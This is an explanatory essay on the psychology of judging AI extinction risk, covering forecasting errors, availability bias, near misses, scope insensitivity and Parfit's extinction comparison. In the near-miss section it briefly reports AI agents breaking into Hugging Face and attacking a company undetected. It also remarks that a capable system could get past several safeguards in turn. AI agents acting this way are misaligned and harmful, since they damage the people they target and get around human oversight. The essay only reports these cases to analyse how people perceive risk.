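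The score can't double again from 64%, because it can't exceed 100%. If AI then halves its failures every six months, the score rises to 82%, 91% and 95.5%. That looks like a slowdown, even though failures keep halving. Someone who expects progress to follow a straight line is therefore likely to underestimate it at low scores and then, near the top, to think it has stopped.

Todd's early forecasts were too low, partly because he misread percentages in this way. He writes that he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he is one forecaster assessing his own forecasts. He also began giving less weight to the older, slower trend at about the same time, which may have helped more.

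### Extending a curve too far

In a legend that Levy and Tasoff retell, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square as on the one before. The king agrees, and later finds that the total exceeds his kingdom's store of rice. The story shows how badly people underestimate doubling, but also that doubling has to stop when supplies run out.

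Most real growth has a limit. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that a logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling, may be a better model over the long run. A virus, for example, spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect, or earlier if people stay at home. Someone who underestimates exponential growth in a laboratory may therefore be applying a sensible lesson from experience, even though their answer is wrong.

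The United States had about 200,000 reported COVID cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had doubled every three days through April, the total would have reached about 205 million, well over half the population. The reported total at the end of April was actually about a million. Participants in the third study who worked through the steps were better at calculating doubling, but continued doubling was still a poor forecast of the epidemic.

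A slight departure from exponential growth can make an exponential forecast much too high. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* simulated epidemics in which the number of new cases per day was 0.4 × C^0.96, where C is the number of cases so far. Growth would be exponential if the exponent were exactly 1. Starting from one case, this formula gives about 4,500 cases after 25 days, while an exponential forecast with the same rate of 0.4 gives about 22,000. The exponential model fitted the simulated data worse and worse as the growth phase got longer.

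Time horizons have no obvious ceiling, but their growth could slow because the money and computing power behind AI progress can't grow at recent rates forever. Growth could also speed up if AI accelerates its own development. If the horizon kept doubling every four months for ten years, it would reach about 13 billion hours, or more than six million years of full-time work. Nobody can say what a task of that length would be, so the forecast becomes meaningless at some point before then.

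A much smaller slowdown would also make the two-year forecast badly wrong. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before. After eight months the horizon would be about 43 hours instead of 48, a difference far too small for METR to detect reliably. After two years it would be about 237 hours, so the forecast of 768 would be 3.2 times too high. The straight-line forecast of 84 hours, which ignores compounding, would be slightly closer, at 2.8 times too low.

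## Judging dangers nobody has lived through

Someone could predict AI progress perfectly and still not know how much to worry about human extinction, because it has never happened. People can judge ordinary dangers from memory, since most know someone who has had a stroke or a car crash. Psychologists and geographers have studied what people do when they have few such memories. Some of their results suggest that people would take too little notice of the risk of extinction by AI, and others suggest that they would take too much.

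### Causes of death and the availability heuristic

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, most people said that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words that begin with R are easier to recall.

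Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same habit in judgements about 41 causes of death. They first asked people which of two causes killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students in the study chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

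In another experiment, people estimated the number of deaths a year from each cause, after learning that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. These are some of their average answers (geometric means):

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
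| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Availability isn't needed to explain this, because people who are unsure of the numbers tend to keep their guesses near the middle. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, including an average of 88 for botulism.

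The evidence for availability is that participants gave higher estimates for dramatic causes of death than for quiet ones that were about as common. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure but about twice what the general pattern would predict, while their estimate for diabetes was about a third of what the pattern would predict. The well-known claim that people overestimate homicide is therefore true of this experiment only relative to that pattern.

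Smallpox is the closest case on the list to a danger known only by reputation, because nobody in the United States had died of it since 1949. People overestimated its death toll, but any wrong guess had to be too high because the true number was zero.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly to blame. The newspapers they checked reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examined this explanation using the original 1978 data and two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated dramatic causes, relative to quiet ones, only in the 1978 data. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama has no effect on people's estimates as if it has one.

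In all three studies, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. If people judged AI this way, they would think extinction had almost no chance of happening, because nobody knows anyone who died in one. Yet about a third of Americans gave strongly worried answers in the polls of autumn 2026, so a lot of people must be using some other method. Pachur points out that estimating how many people a danger kills may be a different mental process from judging how risky it feels, and that media coverage could still affect how risky it feels.

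### Preparing for the last flood

In 1962, the geographer Robert Kates studied how people in LaFollette, Tennessee, and five other places thought about floods. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* quotes Kates's conclusion that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They appeared not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently seen.

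Even this limited concern faded. In *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, Travis recounts that several business owners in LaFollette told the interviewers they had stocked up on sandbags right after the flood. They then gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interview they weren't sure where the bags were.

Experience prepared people better where floods were frequent. Darlington, Wisconsin, flooded often and had its own warning system, while people in Desert Hot Springs, California, where floods were rare, had done almost nothing to prepare. Doing little about a rare flood can be sensible, but it is a mistake if the flood is much bigger than anyone has allowed for.

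Protection against small floods can make that mistake more likely. Dams and levees reduce the number of floods, which seems to make people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky reports a 1978 finding that the remaining floods did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose. AI companies could give the public a similar sense of safety if they quickly fix the small failures that users notice but leave a larger problem unsolved.

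Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced an extinction. The closest example may be the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra about 75,000 years ago. By one reading of the genetic evidence, it left only a few thousand people alive, though later archaeological work has cast doubt on this. The eruption happened long before writing, so nobody remembers it.

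His inference is plausible, but it goes further than the flood studies do. The residents Kates studied had seen real floods and treated the worst of them as the limit of what could happen. People may do the same with AI, for example by treating computer hacking as the worst it can do. But people who have seen no AI disaster have no such limit to start from, and might imagine almost anything.

### Reading the odds or finding them out

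In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it by experience. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of simple gambles. Half read the exact odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted.

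| Choice | Share of those who read the odds | Share of those who sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lose 3 points for certain, rather than take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Take a 10% chance of winning 32 points, rather than 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Take an 80% chance of winning 4 points, rather than 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The first choice is like buying insurance. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so accepting a sure loss of 3 is slightly better. Most people who had read the odds took the sure loss, as if the rare loss were more likely than it was. Most of those who had sampled gambled, as if the rare loss were less likely than it was. The same thing happened with the rare win in the second row and with the 20% chance of getting nothing in the third.

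Small samples explain much of the difference. A typical participant pressed each button seven or eight times, or about 15 times in total. A loss with a 10% chance of occurring on each press has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never occurring in seven presses, so about half of the people who sampled that gamble would not have known that they could lose 32 points.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They confirmed that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by sampling. The difference was larger when one option was certain. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of it remained even when people had seen rare outcomes about as often as the odds predicted, so sampling error doesn't fully explain it.

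Tversky and Kahneman had already estimated how much extra weight people give to small probabilities that they read about. Their formula from 1992 is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in a decision, and δ is about 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 10% chance gets about 17%. These weights come from choices about modest sums of money, and nobody knows whether they hold for human extinction.

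### Which of the two AI resembles

People can't learn from experience how likely extinction is, so they rely on descriptions from news reports, experts' percentages and films. If the laboratory results carry over, we would expect people to give extinction by AI too much weight, which is the opposite of the claim that they neglect the danger. Someone who reads that the median AI researcher puts the chance at 10%, and believes it, would be expected to act as if it were about 17%.

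One possible reply comes from Elke Weber, who helped run the 2004 experiment. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she asked why climate change frightened so few people. Most people had read about it, but in many places their own experience of the weather had included no noticeable harm. Weber argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that statistics about a distant future do little to worry them. If her account also applies to AI, hundreds of uneventful days with a helpful chatbot would influence a person more than an alarming forecast read once.

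Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* (2008), Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer told all participants the exact odds of a series of gambles, but showed only some of them how each gamble turned out. Those who saw the results gave rare outcomes less weight than those who didn't. So experience can weaken the effect of a description even when the description is complete and correct.

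In that experiment, though, the results came from the same gambles that the participants were judging. A mild winter is also some evidence about the climate, but a chatbot writing a good email is hardly any evidence about what a superintelligence would do. People therefore have less reason to be reassured by the chatbot, though it is an open question whether it reassures them anyway.

Forecasts about AI also differ from these experiments, which gave the odds as fact. Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from a fraction of a percent to well over half, and a reader may decide that nobody knows and stop thinking about the danger. People sometimes treat a small probability as zero instead of exaggerating it. Yudkowsky notes that many people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price far below the expected damage. One can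 therefore use the research to predict that people will exaggerate, discount or ignore the danger from AI, depending on which result one picks.

### What a quiet record shows

People often take a long period without a disaster as a sign of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the risk they are trying to rule out. If the chance of a disaster is h each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ.

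| Chance of disaster each year | Chance of 20 quiet years |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

Twenty quiet years count heavily against a yearly risk of 10%, but they are just what one would expect from a risk of 1%. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%. After 20 quiet years, their probability for the higher figure should be

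0.82 / (0.82 + 0.998) = 0.45

The probability given to the higher risk has fallen only from 50% to 45%, although that risk is a hundred times the lower one. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of going without a disaster would fall below 5% only after about 300 years.

If 1,000 towns each have a separate 1% chance of a serious flood every year, about 818 of them will have had no flood after 20 years, and many of their residents will think the danger smaller than it is. About 182 towns will have had at least one, and people there may well think the danger larger than it is. People in the dry towns can learn from the flooded ones. Humanity can't learn about its own extinction this way, because there is no other humanity to observe and nobody would survive to learn from the disaster.

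Nobody can look back on their own species' extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Some philosophers conclude that survival so far is no evidence of safety. Others reply that people might easily not have been here to check, so the fact that they are here is some evidence of safety. In the example above, the two sides disagree only over whether to stay at 50% or move to 45%.

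A more basic difficulty in applying any of this to superintelligence is that none exists yet. Years of safely using weaker systems don't count as quiet years in the calculation, just as dry years before a dam was built don't show that the dam is sound.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but the risk from AI might grow as AI gets more capable. A hypothetical risk that starts at 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year leaves a 97% chance of surviving the first five years, but only a 29% chance of then surviving the next five. People who judged by the first five years would feel safe and have no warning of the greater danger ahead.

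### Near misses that reassure

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. People often learn the wrong lesson from near misses, even though these events could make up for the lack of actual disasters by showing what can go wrong while everyone is still alive. In a dissertation on a flood disaster, Ellwyn Stoddard found that a history of near misses in the region had made early warnings to evacuate less effective.

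Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission and rated how well he had done his job. He made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem that only luck kept from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

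In another of their experiments, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or stop. Everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage, but those who knew the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive. The rover's earlier success made them feel safer, although it gave them no reason to think damage was less likely.

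Surviving a near miss can be evidence of safety when the odds are unknown. A rover that survives 50 storms undamaged is probably tougher than its designers feared. But the participants already knew the odds, so they were wrong to treat a few lucky escapes as evidence that the danger was lower.

How people see a near miss seems to greatly affect how careful they are afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

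Observers can accurately describe the same AI incident in two ways. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one observer could say that the companies contained the attack and nobody was hurt, and another could say that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company before either firm knew about it. The research suggests that the first description would leave people calmer than before and the second would leave them more worried.

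### Acting before the first disaster

Governments usually learn about safety from accidents. After a ship sinks, for example, they may require ships to carry enough lifeboats. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that this system fails for rare catastrophes. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Communities can see a fishery shrinking and agree to protect it, but Wiener thinks people neglect the danger of a catastrophe that has never happened because no example comes to mind.

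He expects this to make experts worry more than the public about dangers without precedent, though the public often worries more about dangers that have already made headlines, such as nuclear accidents. The polls on AI don't clearly support this prediction. The public and researchers answered different questions, so their responses can't be compared exactly, but the polls give no sign of a calm public and alarmed experts.

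Wiener's case for precaution doesn't depend on that prediction. He argues for acting early mainly because people can't correct a mistake that causes extinction. He considers uncertainty alone a poor reason, since people can wait and correct their mistakes with most uncertain risks. One objection is that this argument would justify precautions against any imaginable catastrophe. Wiener answers that precautions need careful analysis too, because they can create catastrophic risks of their own. A long halt to AI development, for example, might delay a defence against a pandemic.

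People can also learn about a disaster that has never happened by studying the steps that would lead to it. If a meltdown at a power station requires three independent safeguards to fail together, and each fails in 10% of tests, the chance of all three failing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The method is less reliable for AI, partly because a capable system that got past one safeguard might get past the others for the same reason, so the failures would not be independent.

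### Testing these ideas on AI

Almost all of this research is about floods, gambles and spacecraft rather than AI. Davies and Roy-Stang, of Carleton University in Canada, reviewed how such biases might affect judgements of AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They think that, because of availability, a film about killer robots or a run of alarming headlines could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, while repeated assurances from companies could make it seem safer. People could also underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

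The review proposes experiments on AI but reports no new ones. In one, researchers would ask people when they first and most recently heard about advanced AI, and how positive or negative those occasions were. If first and last impressions predict people's present views better than what they heard in between, the order in which people hear the arguments affects how dangerous they think AI is.

The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest to directly testing availability. Stories about existential threats made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, as availability predicts. But people may also have learned something new from the stories, and changing one's mind in response to new information isn't a bias.

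Weber's explanation would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a large group of people who rarely use AI the same summary of expert opinion on extinction, then give a randomly chosen half of them a free AI assistant for three months. If harmless daily use weakens the effect of the summary, those with the assistant should end up less worried and less willing to support safety rules than the others. Comparing people who already use AI every day with people who avoid it would be inconclusive, since some people probably avoid AI because they are worried.

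## How people judge the badness of human extinction

Someone who knew the exact chance of human extinction would still have to judge how bad it would be. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent any later generations from existing. Experiments suggest that people respond weakly to large numbers of victims, and that many don't think about later generations unless prompted. This is only partly a mistake, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it matters that future people never exist.

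### The price of 2,000 birds and of 200,000

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to put a price on the damage by surveying what the public would pay to prevent it, so the company hired economists to test whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. Each of three groups read the same story with a different number of birds.

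| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

This is the best-known example of scope insensitivity, in which people's valuation barely changes when the number of victims changes greatly. Few shoppers could spare $8,000, so nobody would expect them to offer 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds. But William Desvousges, who led the study, was surprised by the result because he had expected people to offer more for more birds.

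Offers varied so much within each group that chance could hide a modest difference. The true average for 200,000 birds could plausibly be anywhere from $20 below the average for 2,000 to almost $40 above it. So we can't conclude that people ignored the number completely, though they probably wouldn't have paid even twice as much to save 100 times as many birds.

### Why the number might not register

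The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people who read such a story picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that the amount they offer reflects how the picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. He and the economist Jack Knetsch had also proposed that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. If offering $25 makes someone feel they have done their part, the number of birds won't affect the offer.

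Paul Slovic, who helped run the study of causes of death, has applied a similar idea to human lives. He uses the term "psychic numbing" to describe how our feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. One death can upset us deeply, but we feel hardly any difference between 87 deaths and 88. In one experiment, he and his colleagues found that people valued saving a fixed number of lives in a refugee camp more when fewer people in the camp were at risk. They seemed to respond to the share of people saved rather than the number.

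As an illustration, if how bad a disaster feels grew with the square root of the number of deaths, human extinction would feel about 90 times as bad as a disaster that killed a million people, although it would kill 8,000 times as many. Such numbing might help explain why people in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about as high as that of AI's immediate harms.

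### The economists' objections

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that the bird result came from a poor survey. Shoppers filled in the form themselves, and it described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages would have seen almost no difference between the first two. A few very large offers also made the averages unreliable. With the most extreme answers removed, offers rose significantly with the share of birds saved. But removing them discards people who may really care that much, and Carson still counts the study as evidence of scope insensitivity.

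Two other researchers gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. They reported no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson re-analysed their data with a test better suited to steadily rising numbers and found one. By his equation, people offered about twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, which is a very weak sensitivity to scope.

People may also have sensible reasons for not paying more. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, respondents valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. In another study, people would pay for two rises in the water level of California's Mono Lake but thought a third was worth little, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers.

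Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for different amounts of a good, including one about preventing deaths in car accidents. He designs such surveys himself and wanted to defend them, just as Exxon wanted to discredit them. (Kevin Boyle, one of the economists Exxon hired, writes that his team worked without guidance from the company. But Desvousges, in his preface to the 2010 edition, thanks Exxon staff for their guidance on all aspects of the research.)

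Later results are mixed. *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies* (Ojea and Loureiro, 2011) combined many surveys and found that people generally respond to the amount, though the result depends on how researchers measure it. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Faria Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) surveyed Norwegians about Arctic oil spills of four sizes. In its main analysis, what people offered to pay differed significantly only between preventing a very large spill and preventing a small one.

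People therefore do not always ignore numbers. But most of these tests check only whether people will pay more to get more, so someone who offers $30 to save a thousand lives and $35 to save a million would pass. Each respondent in the bird study also saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare what different amounts of money will buy. People asked about extinction are in a similar position to those respondents, unless the question also describes a smaller disaster.

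### Parfit's comparison

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these outcomes and the death of everyone is the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% dying or the one between 99% and 100% dying. He expected most people to choose the first. He thought the second was greater, because the survivors of a war that killed 99% could rebuild and humanity could still have a long future.

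Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned this into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they didn't specify what caused the deaths. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% to make recovery more believable.

A little algebra shows what the answer depends on. Let N be the badness of killing everyone now alive and F the badness of losing humanity's future. If badness grows in proportion to deaths and humanity is certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe, the first difference is 0.8N and the second is 0.2N + F. Extinction is then "uniquely bad", in the sense Schubert and colleagues use, if

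F > 0.6N

With Parfit's 99%, F would have to exceed 0.98N. The new version should therefore make it easier to agree with him. Doubts about recovery work the other way. If the smaller catastrophe has a probability q of also destroying humanity's future, the condition becomes

(1 − 2q)F > 0.6N

If there is a 25% chance that humanity never recovers, F has to be twice as large as before for the second difference to be greater than the first. If the chance is 50% or more, the second difference can't be greater, however much someone values the future.

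### What changed people's answers

The main experiment had 1,251 British participants, and a repeat had 855 Americans. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions:

- The control version described catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people.
- In the animal version, the victims were zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.
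- The long-term version was the control version plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the fact that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction.
- The utopia version promised that, unless everyone died, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The researchers also tested 196 Oxford students and 71 people, many from the effective altruism movement, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. These two groups received only the control or utopia version. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and the 100% catastrophe as the worst.

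| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. When given no further prompt, about four in five of the British and American participants thought the first difference was greater.

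Leaving out people who gave a different ranking could distort the comparison, because their share varied between versions. In Britain it was 17% for the control version and 22% for the reminder. But the pattern remains if we count everyone who took part. The British shares are then 19% for the control version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia.

Schubert and colleagues expected people to think less about individual suffering when the victims were zebras, or when extinction came through sterilisation and nobody died, and so to notice more readily that a whole species would be lost. The results fit this, though the sterilisation effect was weaker in the United States and could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The zebra result could also arise because many people who care about wildlife want to preserve species more than individual animals. They would judge the loss of the last zebras by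 a different standard even if they thought just as much about the suffering.

### Attention, expectations and values

The long-term reminder more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, though it didn't describe a particular catastrophe or promise a good future. Many people had apparently not thought about the future, since it is hard to see why the reminder would have this effect if they had already considered the future and decided that it mattered little. The reminder may also have suggested which answer the researchers considered thoughtful, and a reminder about the suffering of the dying might have shifted answers the other way. Still, the loss of the future is such an obvious consequence of extinction that people shouldn't need much prompting to consider it.

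The utopia version changes people's expectations as well as their attention. It tells them that the future will be excellent, while participants in an earlier survey by the same researchers expected it to be only about as good as the present. A person might think about future generations and care a lot about them, yet still not find extinction uniquely bad because they expect those generations to have mediocre lives.

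If we assume that the extra information never moves anyone away from finding extinction uniquely bad, the British results divide into four groups of similar size:

- 23% found it uniquely bad without any prompt.
- 27% needed the reminder.
- 27% also needed the promise of an excellent future.
- 23% were unmoved even by that.

This division is rough, since different people saw each version. People who read the utopia version were also told that humanity was certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of the third group may not have been responding to the quality of the future. Some may have doubted that humanity could recover after losing 80% of its people.

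Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view. But people who do well on the test differ from others in many ways, and philosophers who have thought carefully about extinction for years still disagree about whether it is uniquely bad.

### Whether future people count

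Parfit's conclusion depends largely on whether it is good for more happy people to exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million for every person now alive. Even if each of those lives counted for only a millionth as much as a present life, losing them all would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

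On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Never existing isn't bad for anyone, so F is zero apart from what the future means to people alive now. Extinction is then terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the last fifth of those deaths is no worse than any other fifth. Choosing the first difference is therefore correct on this view.

Both views have awkward consequences. If creating happy people is good, a couple who decide against having a happy child seem to have passed up a chance to do good, much as if they had declined to help a stranger, and few people believe that. If creating happy people isn't good, a possible person's happiness doesn't count in favor of having them. But most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, and it seems odd to count a possible person's misery and ignore their happiness.

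Parfit also pointed out that ordinary policy decisions raise a problem for the person-affecting view. A decision to use up the world's resources would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people would exist. Those born into the poorer world would never have existed otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the decision harmed them, yet the decision still looks wrong.

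The public has no clear position on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Americans surveyed by Schubert and colleagues gave an average answer of 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. People also have reasons for caring about the future that don't involve counting lives. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the reasons participants found strongest included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people who would die.

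We can tell a bias from a moral view by asking whether a person would stand by the judgement after noticing what they had left out. The people who changed their judgement after only a reminder had overlooked something that mattered by their own standards. A person who has thought about future generations and gives them little weight has made no cognitive error, even if the total view turns out to be correct. If they give preventing extinction low priority, that may be their considered view, and teaching them about biases would give them no reason to change it.

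However, this defence only partly justifies the low priority people give to extinction. Even if we ignore future people, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million of the eight billion people alive today, which would be an enormous problem on almost any moral view.

### Where people rank it

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, asking about human extinction from any cause, including AI. The median chance of extinction this century that Americans gave them was 5%. In one study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much priority society should give them, from 1 (highest) to 8 (lowest).

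| Issue | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 2.63 |
| Poverty | 2.84 |
| Education | 3.45 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 |
| Law and order | 5.05 |
| Human extinction | 5.32 |
| Transportation | 5.86 |
| Car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction came sixth, but people disagreed more about its rank than about that of any other issue. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top or bottom and relatively few in the middle.

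Extinction seemed far more urgent when Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about it on its own. Of these, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when asked how likely extinction would need to be to deserve that priority, the same people gave a median answer of 30%, and 71.4% gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. Since 62.7% and 71.4% add up to 134%, at least 34% of participants must have agreed that reducing the risk should be the top priority while setting a threshold that their own estimate didn't meet.

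These people's answers are clearly inconsistent, which can be a sign of careless judgement but doesn't show in which direction they erred. They may have agreed too readily with a worthy-sounding statement, or they may have set the threshold too high because 30% felt reasonable. In China, 143 participants gave higher figures, with a median estimate of 15% and a median threshold of 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to correct for scope insensitivity by giving half of 1,000 Americans a smaller disaster to compare extinction with. This group set a threshold for a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people before setting one for extinction. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they gave extinction hardly any more priority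 than the control group did.

Another experiment taught people to multiply the chance of an event by how bad it would be. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The training didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without training. People may give a number loosely, to mean that extinction is a real possibility, and choose it more carefully when they know they will have to calculate with it.

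Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. However, the control groups in these two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale, which ran from −3 for the other issues to +3 for extinction. That gap is much larger than the effect of either intervention, so differences in the questions or participants can change the ranking.

People may also doubt that spending more would help much. In one study, 92.4% of participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction may not seem worth taking money from hospitals. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst possible outcome can still rank it sixth if they know how a hospital would use another billion dollars but not how anyone would use it to prevent extinction.

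## Waiting for others to react

Someone may believe that AI could wipe out humanity and still do nothing, because nobody around them seems alarmed. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky used one of their experiments to argue that people would keep waiting until it was too late to do much about AI. The 2026 calls to slow AI down make it possible to check parts of his argument.

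### Smoke in a waiting room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) gave students questionnaires to fill in, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
| --- | --- |
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students | 38% of groups |

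If each of the three students in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). With only eight groups, the true reporting rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, but even 75% is far below 98%. Some groups kept working when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley thought the others' calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure, tries to look calm while watching the others, and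 takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

It makes sense to learn from other people's reactions, but it is easy to learn too much from them by assuming that people have made up their minds when they are still waiting for others to react. Suppose a student thinks the smoke is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and sees two people staying calm. If those two had judged the smoke for themselves, each might stay calm 25% of the time when it was dangerous and 90% of the time when it was harmless. Their calm should then lower the student's estimate of the danger from 50% to 7%. But if they are also waiting for someone else to react, each might stay calm 85% of the time even when the smoke is dangerous, about the rate that would produce the 38% in the experiment. Then the estimate should fall only to 47%.

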